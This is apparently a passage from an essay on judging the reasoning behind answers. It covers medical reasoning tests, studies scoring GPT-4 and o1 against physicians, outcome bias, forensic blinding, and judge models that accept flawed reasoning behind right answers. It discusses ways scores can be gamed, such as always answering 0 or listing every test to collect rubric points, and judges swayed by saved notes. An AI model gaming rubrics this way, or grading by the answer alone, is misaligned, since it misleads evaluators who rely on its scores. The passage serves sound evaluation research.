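The choice of panel affects the marks too. In *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, researchers scored the same answers from 985 French students against three panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 against doctors in training, 67.1 against less experienced qualified doctors, and 65.4 against experienced ones. These small differences could move a student across a pass mark.

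Supporters of the test point out that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and a group of 105 students averaged 64.9. This is some evidence that the test measures a skill doctors acquire. But experienced doctors write the scoring key, so other experienced doctors would tend to score well even on questions where the profession shares a mistaken habit.

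In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) found that cautious answers tend to score higher because panels seldom choose the ends of the scale. Their reanalysis of one test showed that a candidate who answered 0 to everything would have beaten most of the real candidates. They concluded that nobody should recommend this way of scoring. They also objected that claims of reliability rest on alpha, which ignores how much the scores would change with a different panel.

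In a 2018 study that was partly a reply, Lubarsky and colleagues noted that the test in question had a panel of only eight, and they repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of at least 15.

| Test | Average real score | Random guessing | Answering 0 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 35.9 | 53.2 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

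Always answering 0 no longer beat most candidates, but it did far better than guessing. In radiation oncology it scored slightly higher than the average medical student's 51.6. With a common pass mark of two standard deviations below the average, a candidate using this strategy would have passed two of the three tests. The researchers found no sign that real candidates had used it, but they accept that it is a serious threat to the test.

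One proposed remedy is to remove questions whose most popular answer is 0. In the radiation oncology test, the strategy stopped working once such questions fell from 24% of the total to less than 7%. But candidates then rarely have to recognise an irrelevant finding. Someone auditing AI answers would need to keep such questions, because the correct response to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as the Penholt page, is 0.

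Other test writers have changed the scoring key. Amini and colleagues took the panel's average answer as correct and gave less credit to answers further from it. This prevents two opposite answers from both scoring highly, but the panel still decides what is correct. Recent tests have kept the older method. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, for instance, used a key supplied by 13 geriatricians and states that the scores reflect agreement with expert opinion, not with an external standard.

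### Do the instruments agree with each other?

If these instruments all measure the same ability, a student who does well on one should do well on the others. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* (Covin, Longo and colleagues, 2020) tested this with about 230 American medical students.

The students took a 72-question test in the script concordance format, but with one correct answer to each question. They also wrote notes on a simulated patient. The researchers scored these notes with a checklist of 24 reasoning tasks, giving a point each time a task appeared, and used another instrument to score only the summary statement. Sixteen of the students wrote notes on a second patient, and the researchers scored those notes with a rubric covering the patient's history and examination, the possible diagnoses and the planned tests.

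| Pair of instruments | Notes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question test and task checklist | 229 | 0.17 |
| Question test and summary score | 227 | 0.11 |
| Task checklist and summary score | 227 | 0.16 |
| Question test and note rubric | 16 | 0.38 |
| Task checklist and note rubric | 16 | 0.71 |

A correlation of 1 would mean two instruments ranked the students identically, and 0 would mean no relationship. A correlation of 0.17 means one score accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. The only high figure, 0.71, comes from 16 notes, so the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.9. It may also partly reflect length, because a longer note has more chances to earn points on the checklist.

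The raters agreed closely within each instrument, with intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.98, so careless scoring doesn't explain the low correlations between instruments. Covin and colleagues suggest that the instruments measure different components of reasoning. This is plausible because weighing a finding on a five-point scale is a different task from summarising a patient's history.

Another likely reason is that reasoning varies widely from case to case. Fournier and colleagues note that solving one clinical problem poorly predicts solving another. A student who knows a lot about breathlessness may know little about memory loss. Most of the students in the comparison wrote about only one patient.

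The reliability of the script concordance test gives an idea of how little one case reveals. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, which treats the cases as interchangeable, a test of *k* cases has a reliability of

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the reliability of a single case. If 25 cases reach 0.78, then *r* is only about 0.12, and four cases would reach about 0.36. Ratings at work have the same problem. Supervisors need to observe a trainee with 12 to 14 patients before their short structured ratings become acceptably reliable.

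These figures concern judgments about a person, so a grader can still decide whether one diagnosis, or one answer about a bridge, had good reasons behind it. But the grader shouldn't infer from a few well-reasoned answers that the doctor or the model generally reasons well. The low correlations also mean that a high score on one instrument can't replace scores on the others, which matters for the AI results in the next section.

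### Looking for missed opportunities

All these instruments assess candidates who know they are being assessed. Hospitals also need to judge the reasoning behind real diagnoses, often months later and from the patient's record alone. The Safer Dx instrument, developed by Hardeep Singh and colleagues in Houston, gives reviewers a list of questions, such as whether the doctor overlooked a warning sign in the history, whether anyone followed up an abnormal test result, and whether the findings should have led to more tests.

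The reviewer then decides whether there was a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis, given the information that was available or the doctor should have obtained. A missed opportunity counts even if the patient recovered without harm. If a disease showed no recognisable signs until the second visit, a wrong diagnosis at the first may involve no missed opportunity. Likewise, the model that relied on the December 1930 newspaper would not have missed an opportunity, as long as a reasonable search would have found nothing better.

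The instrument is less suited to identifying lucky successes. If a trainee correctly diagnosed migraine without checking for fever, the diagnosis was still timely, so there was no missed opportunity to find. Hospitals also tend to review records in which something appears to have gone wrong, such as an unexpected return to hospital, so most lucky diagnoses would never reach a reviewer. The records that reviewers do see usually include the final diagnosis, and several of the instrument's questions refer to it. This makes it hard to judge the earlier reasoning without being influenced by the outcome.

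## What happened when medical reasoning scores were applied to AI?

In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Cabral and colleagues in Boston used the Revised-IDEA tool, the 10-point scale for doctors' admission notes, to score GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For comparison, they recruited 21 attending physicians, who are fully qualified, and 18 residents, who are still in training. Each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases, and GPT-4 worked through all 20.

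Each case had four stages: the patient's complaint and vital signs, further questions, the physical examination, and test results (Mitchell, 2024, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*). At each stage, the doctors and GPT-4 had to list possible diagnoses and justify them. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* gives the results.

| | GPT-4 | Attending physicians | Residents |
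|---|---|---|---|
| Median score out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of scoring 8 or more | 99% | 76% | 56% |
| Answers with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4's error rate was much higher than the residents' but almost the same as the attending physicians'. According to Rheumatology Republic's *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning*, 11 of GPT-4's answers contained errors, compared with 10 of the attending physicians' and 2 of the residents'.

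The residents had the lowest scores but made the fewest mistakes, possibly because a fuller explanation earns more marks but also has more chances for mistakes. The tool doesn't measure accuracy, so Cabral and colleagues counted the errors separately. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors, though its diagnoses were about as accurate as theirs.

### A score with no room at the top

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 under the title *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The table uses the figures from that version, which corrects the number of residents' answers.

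| | Answers | Full marks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 80 | 78 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 47 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| Residents | 72 | 16 | 22% |

A score this close to the maximum can't show whether a later model is better. A new model that earned full marks on all 80 answers would differ from o1-preview on only two. If the two models were equally good, both differences would favour the same model half the time, so the result would be very weak evidence that the new model is better.

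The instructions help explain the high scores. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which are nearly the same items that earn points on the tool. A model will usually supply whatever it is asked for, whereas doctors vary a great deal in how much of their reasoning they write down, and their scores reflect that difference. Full marks are weak evidence of sound reasoning in a model that always writes its reasoning down, because it would probably earn them with unsound reasoning too.

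Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared in each list at the first stage. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the medians for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. This comparison used only 18 cases, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Models don't always reach the top of the scale. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a pilot study with ten cases, the median score was 7.5 for ordinary GPT-4, 8.5 for a version with extra training and 7.0 for ten residents. The cases may have been harder or the raters stricter than in studies with higher scores. The researchers also counted 7 or more as a high score, whereas Cabral and colleagues used 8 and the tool's developers used 6, so the studies' shares of high scores aren't comparable.

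Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues report in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) that researchers increasingly use the tool to study AI. Their own study tested a different measure, meant to show how well the case supports a diagnosis. They gave the case to a separate language model and calculated how predictable the name of each proposed diagnosis then was. Given one correct and one incorrect diagnosis at random, the measure would score the correct one better about 67% of the time. The score also depends on how common the name is in ordinary text, so a rare disease could score badly even with strong evidence for it.

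### Looking for false statements

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, checked GPT-4's reasoning for mistakes. They took questions from the US medical licensing exam, removed the answer options, and asked the model to list possible diagnoses and then choose one. Two physicians on the team read 100 of its explanations without seeing the question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false logic or inaccuracies in 65% of the explanations for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct ones.

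A flaw is therefore 3.6 times as common when the answer is wrong. GPT-4 got 78% of the full set right with these instructions. If the same share of the 100 explanations came with right answers, the figures would be roughly as follows.

| | Flaw found | No flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 14 | 64 |
| Wrong answer | 14 | 8 |

When a doctor finds a flaw in the AI's reasoning, the answer is about as likely to be right as wrong, but even when the doctor finds none, about one answer in nine is wrong.

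The 18% is a rough guide to how often GPT-4's correct answers were lucky. It may be too high, because some of the false statements probably didn't weaken the argument. It may also be too low, because the physicians couldn't compare the explanation with the case. If GPT-4 had invented a fever for a patient and reasoned well from there, the physicians couldn't have noticed. They would have passed the Penholt trace for the same reason.

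The paper gives no figure for how closely the two physicians agreed about flaws. It reports an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per explanation behind correct answers, but it also reports that 18% of those explanations contained at least one, which would make the average at least 0.18. One of these numbers must be wrong or based on a different count.

Savage and colleagues also tried prompts asking for other styles of reasoning, such as explaining the biology of the disease or updating probabilities. GPT-4 wrote in each style, but its accuracy stayed between 72% and 78%. They suggest that the model may have chosen a diagnosis first and then explained it in the requested style, which a later section examines.

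### A rubric that checks the findings

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used a rubric that scores both the reasoning and its accuracy. Each doctor named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. The findings could earn up to 12 points in total, and the final diagnosis up to 2. Doctors earned nothing for naming a wrong diagnosis, but they didn't lose marks for reasoning appropriately about it, so the rubric gives some credit for sound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

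The researchers randomly assigned 50 doctors to use their usual reference sources either with or without GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors with GPT-4 gained little from it, although it could score far higher alone than they did. Goh and colleagues suggest that better instructions to the model might have helped the doctors, since the research team had carefully refined its own instructions before testing GPT-4 alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed research on doctors who use AI and found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning.

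The rubric was moderately reliable. Agreement between the graders (kappa) was 0.66, and Cronbach's alpha was 0.64. Alpha rose to 0.67 when the researchers left out the final diagnosis. The change is small, but it fits the idea that reaching the right answer and reasoning well are partly separate.

This rubric may also leave little room to measure further improvement. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the same six cases, its median score was 97%. With so few cases, they couldn't show that it was better than GPT-4, and they couldn't quite rule out that it was no better than the doctors without AI.

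### Do long answers earn the marks?

Brodeur and colleagues found the largest gap on five cases about managing a patient's care. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors using GPT-4 and 34% for doctors using ordinary references.

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a newsletter article by the physician allenlimd, offers a less flattering explanation of the 89%. The scoring mostly adds points for each suitable item and rarely takes any away. One question, on unexplained weight loss, had 22 items worth a total of 19 points. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food. A model that lists everything can therefore collect most of the points and outscore a doctor who picks only the few tests that matter.

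Another of the experiments had the same problem. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders still rated the plan "helpful", one level below full marks.

This criticism of the rubric is convincing, but long lists may not explain the whole result. On the same management cases and under the same rubric, GPT-4 scored less than half as much as o1-preview. Length could account for that gap only if GPT-4's answers were much shorter or less thorough. The graders also differed, because the scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from an earlier study.

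In their emergency-room experiment, Brodeur and colleagues allowed at most five diagnoses, which removed the advantage of a long list. They compared o1, the full version of the model, with two attending physicians on the records of 76 real patients. The graders could rarely tell which lists came from a model. When patients first arrived, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. By admission, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the physicians.

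So o1 could do well without listing everything, at least when little information was available. But this experiment scored only the diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether o1 had good reasons for them.

### Models that overreact to new findings

Candidates taking the script concordance test only choose a point on a five-point scale, so they can't earn credit for a long explanation. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark from 750 of the test's questions. These came from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, so the models were unlikely to have seen most of the questions in training.

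| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the collections but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

OpenAI's GPT-4o also did better than its o1-preview, reversing their order on the Revised-IDEA tool, where o1-preview had almost perfect marks. Covin and colleagues found a similar pattern among medical students, whose scores on one instrument poorly predicted their scores on another.

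AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' poor results to overconfidence. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concludes that advanced models often give too much weight to trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the patient's information changes. A model that gives trivial details too much weight would treat the Penholt page as strong evidence for 1931.

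Some of the deficit may come from the scoring, however, because a model that answers +2 where most experts answer +1 loses marks even though it has the direction right. Gemini's 54.4% is also not much higher than the scores for always answering 0 on the tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, though those tests used different questions.

Researchers can separate real overconfidence from a habit of using the ends of the scale by asking for probabilities and comparing them with published evidence. Brodeur and colleagues did this with five primary-care cases that 553 doctors and other clinicians had already answered. An expert panel had set the reference probabilities from the medical literature. GPT-4 and o1-preview gave broadly similar estimates, while the clinicians' estimates varied much more. For one heart disease test, o1-preview's estimate of the probability of disease after the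 result was much closer to the reference than GPT-4's or the clinicians'. Five cases are too few to overturn the results of a 750-question benchmark, but they suggest that the models' weakness depends partly on how researchers measure it.

All of these scores are for older models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and o1-preview with o3, GPT-5 and later models, and the other developers have replaced theirs too. Whether the newest models still overreact to small findings remains an open question.

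### Scoring each stage separately

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 published cases. Each case had questions on possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and other points of reasoning. The researchers switched off optional reasoning modes and web search, so the models might have done better in ordinary use.

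The models were best at the final diagnosis and worst at listing possible diagnoses, where they often failed more than 80% of the time. But a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, will get all eight right only 17% of the time. With partial credit, accuracy on these lists was about 75%, according to Peter Attia MD, a health website. Accuracy was still 21 percentage points lower on lists than on final diagnoses in a statistical model that Rao and colleagues fitted to accuracy on each question.

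Brodeur and colleagues had rated AI lists of diagnoses much more favourably than Rao and colleagues did, partly because they scored them more leniently. On published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview could earn full marks for a list containing the right diagnosis, however many wrong ones it also included. Rao and colleagues failed any list with a single wrong entry. Neither rule measures whether the model had a good reason for including each disease.

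To sum up the five stages, Rao and colleagues created a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy at each stage on five evenly spaced axes, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies are *a* to *e*, in order around the plot, the score is

(*ab* + *bc* + *cd* + *de* + *ea*) / 5.

The score is meant to penalize a model that is strong at some stages and weak at others, but it doesn't always do so, as three hypothetical models show.

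| Accuracy at the five stages | Average accuracy | PrIME-LLM score |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 80% | 0.65 |
| 100%, 50%, 100%, 50%, 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The second model performs much less evenly across stages than the first but scores slightly higher, because its two weak stages are next to each other on the plot. Changing only the order of the stages lowers its score to 0.60.

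Rao and colleagues point out that the new score separates the models more widely than accuracy does. The scores range from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ranges from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from how the score is calculated. A model with the same accuracy at every stage scores the square of that accuracy, and squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The results for each stage are more useful than the combined score because they show where a model goes wrong.

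### Scoring only the diagnosis after a series of questions

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that *Science* published in October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

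This is a harder test of information gathering than a written case that supplies all the findings, because a system that never asks about a fever may not learn that the patient has one. But the accuracy figures still come from answer-only grading, which gives the same credit to a system that ruled out the alternatives and to one that guessed a common disease after a few irrelevant tests.

The record of questions and tests could help a reviewer tell these apart. If the system requested a test to distinguish meningitis from migraine before giving its diagnosis, that is some evidence that it was considering both. A justification written afterwards is weaker evidence, because the system could have mentioned meningitis without ever checking for it.

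## Can graders judge reasoning without being swayed by the answer?

People tend to rate a decision more highly when it turns out well, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. A grader with this bias would find the Penholt trace more convincing after learning that 1931 is correct.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

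Across seven such pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, and many students said they had remembered and repeated their earlier rating. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The gap in ratings between success and failure ranged from 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original experiment. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64, with a margin of error from 0.21 to 1.08, so a grader's sincere intention to ignore the answer is weak protection against being swayed by it.

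Experts have the same bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which an anesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The outcome significantly changed the ratings in 15 of the 21 cases. The reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice, which may have left more room for bias than written criteria would.

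Knowing the outcome also affects teachers who grade reasoning. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors of Dutch trainee doctors six cases to score out of 10. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The trainee made the same mistake in both versions of the case, but the patient recovered in one and turned out to have a clot in the other. The supervisors rewarded lucky successes, with scores across the six cases averaging 6.26 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones, on either side of the usual Dutch pass mark of 6.

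The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the cases again, but their scores did not change. About 97% of their comments were about the trainee's process, not the outcome, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had influenced the feedback.

A bad outcome doesn't always lower the rating. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 participants, most of them emergency physicians, rated the care in four cases. A bad outcome lowered the ratings in three cases but not in the fourth, a headache case written as an example of excellent care. Outcomes may matter less when the quality of the care is obvious, but one case is weak evidence for this.

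### When an outcome is fair evidence

It can be reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, as Baron and Hershey accept. If a patient dies in surgery, an outsider who hasn't seen the medical notes may fairly suspect they contained a warning. Outcomes also help people estimate an unknown risk over a series of similar decisions. Neither reason applied to the students, who knew the risk was 8% and had all the information the physician had.

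A grader who sees only an AI's answer, "1954", and learns that it is wrong has good reason to suspect the reasoning. GPT-4's explanations, for example, were flawed more often when its diagnoses were wrong than when they were correct. But a grader who has the question, the trace and every page the model opened can check the reasoning directly, so in principle knowing whether the answer is right adds nothing.

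Graders overlook things, so a wrong answer is a good reason to check the reasoning again, though the evidence may turn out to have been misleading. But rechecking only wrong answers can introduce bias. Baron and Hershey observe that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

### How forensic laboratories keep examiners blind

Forensic scientists have three main remedies for this kind of influence. The simplest is to withhold information the examiner doesn't need. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, a 2025 experiment, shows why. Participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, one of whom had supposedly committed similar crimes. The researchers had assigned that history at random, but participants thought that person looked more like the criminal and picked that face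 more often. None of the three was the criminal, yet 57% of participants identified one of them.

Some information is both necessary and biasing, such as the suspect's print in a fingerprint comparison. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Itiel Dror writes in *Biased and Biasing* that the official investigation found circular reasoning in the FBI's work, and that the FBI laboratory responded partly by making its procedure more linear.

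In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure limits how far the examiner may change the first analysis and requires a record of any changes. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. As *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes it, experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning anything else about the case.

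The third remedy is blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion. Scientific American describes a Rhode Island firearms case in which examiners matched two cartridge cases by focusing on a few marks that lined up. They missed an obvious difference, rounded corners on one and square corners on the other. Other examiners made the problem worse by checking the match without being blind to the first conclusion, and only an outside expert found the error.

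Blind checks change conclusions. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, a 2020 field study, found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times larger when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. If examiners disagreed in 5% of ordinary reviews, they would disagree in about 21% of blind ones. The result shows that ordinary reviewers tend to go along with their colleagues. But these were real cases, in which nobody knew for certain which gun had fired the shot, so the study doesn't show that blind reviewers are right more often.

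### Right answers with deliberately broken reasoning

Judge models could have a similar weakness, because a model that can solve a problem may check the answer and neglect the steps. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. They made the solutions by introducing one of four flaws:

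- removing a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information nobody gave;
- shuffling the steps;
- deleting an essential step;
- replacing the reasoning with a circular argument.

Nine reasoning models graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. The researchers gave the models examples of graded work and told them to judge the validity of the reasoning. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or less than 3 for a flawed one. The researchers also tested 195 Americans on a smaller set.

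| Task | Models' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution with a right answer | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1, an older model, had the lowest score in the bottom row. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. People did better than most of the models, but the comparison favors them because they graded only school-level word problems, while the models also graded harder competition problems. Models trained specifically to score individual steps had similar trouble.

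Sun and colleagues had another model classify the graders' written reasoning to see how they graded. The graders often solved the problem themselves and then checked whether the answers matched. They either missed the flaw or noticed something odd and invented an excuse for it. These classifications are rough, since they matched the researchers' own in only 74 of 100 sampled cases.

Another experiment tested whether the answer itself affected the verdict by adding 1 to the final answer in flawed solutions that four open models had accepted. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, although the steps were the same. Some of this change is proper, because a solution with a wrong answer should fail. Stronger evidence comes from a version that kept the text the same and changed only the model's internal representation of the answer. The models then criticised flaws in the reasoning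 far more often, instead of overlooking or excusing them.

Some of the "flawed" solutions are better than the scoring implies. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The circular solution attributes the answer, 20, to an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also includes a check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as an error, and the model did credit the student with an equation that the student never wrote. Still, checking that 20 fits both conditions is a good reason to accept the answer, much like multiplying the six primes. Whether a step is missing can also be a matter of taste, and people did little better than chance at spotting missing steps. The failure rates therefore include some disagreement about how complete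 a solution has to be.

### Does giving a judge the correct answer help?

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which four smaller models looked for faulty steps in solutions, with and without the correct answer. The study used 200 solutions for each of three kinds of fault: redundant steps, logically invalid steps, and failures to notice problems such as a missing condition. Eleven of the 12 comparisons between the two conditions showed no significant difference, and the difference in the other was negligible.

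This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that the answer affects the verdict, because the two experiments changed different things. Sun and colleagues changed whether the solution's answer was right, while Ling and colleagues changed whether the judge was told the right answer. Telling a judge the answer adds little if it can already work it out. Ling and colleagues also asked for a verdict on each step, which may make the judge less likely to excuse a bad argument because its answer is right, though neither study tested this explanation.

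The pilot study gives no evidence that a judge needs the reference answer to find faulty steps. Since the answer could also bias the judge, there is little reason to provide it at that stage.

### How far can a judge model be trusted?

Studies by Ren and colleagues and by Ovalle and colleagues found that judge models often disagree with people about reasoning. But even a judge that usually agrees with people can miss flawed reasoning behind right answers, which is the failure that matters most here. Suppose experts find that 60 of 100 solutions have right answers and sound reasoning, 30 have wrong answers and flawed reasoning, and 10 have right answers and flawed reasoning. A judge that looks only at the answer will agree with the experts on 90 solutions but miss the flawed reasoning in the last 10. Tests of a judge should therefore report its accuracy on right answers with flawed reasoning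 separately, as Sun and colleagues do.

Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judge models favoured longer answers and their own work. Ren and colleagues addressed the bias towards a model's own work by not letting any model vote on its own solutions. Hiding which model wrote an answer may not be enough, because a model that judges its own work is likely to rely on the same false information that caused its mistakes. If it learned in training that Aldermoor and Penholt are the same town, it would not flag the Penholt page as a problem.

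The circular solutions partly test whether polished writing fools judges. Sun and colleagues had a model write them in a confident, academic and wordy style to disguise the lack of logic. Most of the judges caught most of them, and did worse on solutions that simply left out a step. But long answers can still earn extra marks under a rubric that awards a point for each suitable item, as with the medical management cases.

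A judge's earlier conversations can also affect its grades. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let models keep notes from chats with a user and then asked them to evaluate work that the user presented. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After users asked for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. A judge model should therefore start each grading session without saved notes.

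### Rubric grading in FrontierScience

A rubric can reduce the weight of the final answer by giving marks for particular steps. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark with two sets of questions. The Olympiad questions have short answers, which a judge model compares with a reference. The Research questions are open-ended tasks written by scientists, each with its own 10-point rubric. A response to one of these succeeds if it earns at least 7 points. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, succeeded on 77% of the Olympiad questions and 25% of the Research questions.

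One Research question concerns waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its rubric gives 1 point for limiting the analysis to the first two harmonics, 1 point for the general equation relating the waves' frequency to their wavelength, and 1.5 points for deriving the condition that makes the waves unstable. A response that gave only the last result would fail, while one whose only mistake was in that last step could still earn 8.5 points. This clearly improves on answer-only grading, because a lucky guess earns little credit and good work that ends in an error still earns substantial credit.

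But many of the items reward a correct result wherever it came from. A model that remembered the general equation could earn that point without deriving it. The judge, GPT-5, sees the question, the response and the rubric, and is instructed to follow the rubric even where the rubric seems wrong. This stops the judge from substituting its own opinion, but a response may lose marks for using a valid method the scientist didn't anticipate, and a false statement that no item covers may go unpenalized. The judge also sees the correct results, because the rubric contains them.

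Wang and colleagues report that the judge's scores did not differ meaningfully from people's, but they give no figures. Their guidelines for question writers allow a gap of up to half a point, which is enough to turn a score of 6.5 into a success. They acknowledge that the rubrics are less objective than checking a single number. GPT-5 judged its own responses, and it tied with GPT-5.2 for first place on the Research questions. Its rank could reflect self-preference, but the question writers had discarded or changed questions that were easy for OpenAI's models, which would have lowered those models' scores.

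### What a grader should see, and in what order

Withholding the reference answer does little if the grader already knows it or can work it out. Sun and colleagues' graders could solve almost all of the problems themselves. A grader that learned in training that the Aldermoor bridge opened in 1931 may check the reasoning less carefully when it sees that year on the Penholt page.

One solution is to use only questions that the grader can't answer. An auditor can check this by asking the grader each question in a separate session, since asking during grading would encourage it to compare answers. But using only these questions restricts the audit to obscure facts. Another solution is to mask the answer by replacing 1931 with "year A" throughout the sources, the trace and the final answer, and any other year with "year B" and so on. The grader then can't tell whether year A is right and has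 to check whether the page describes the right bridge. Masking won't always work, because a page might reveal the year by saying that the bridge opened the year after some famous event. None of the studies above tested masking on factual questions.

The forensic procedures suggest the following order for grading an answer about the bridge.

1. Show the grader only the question. The grader writes down what would count as good evidence, such as a page that names the Aldermoor bridge and gives its opening year.
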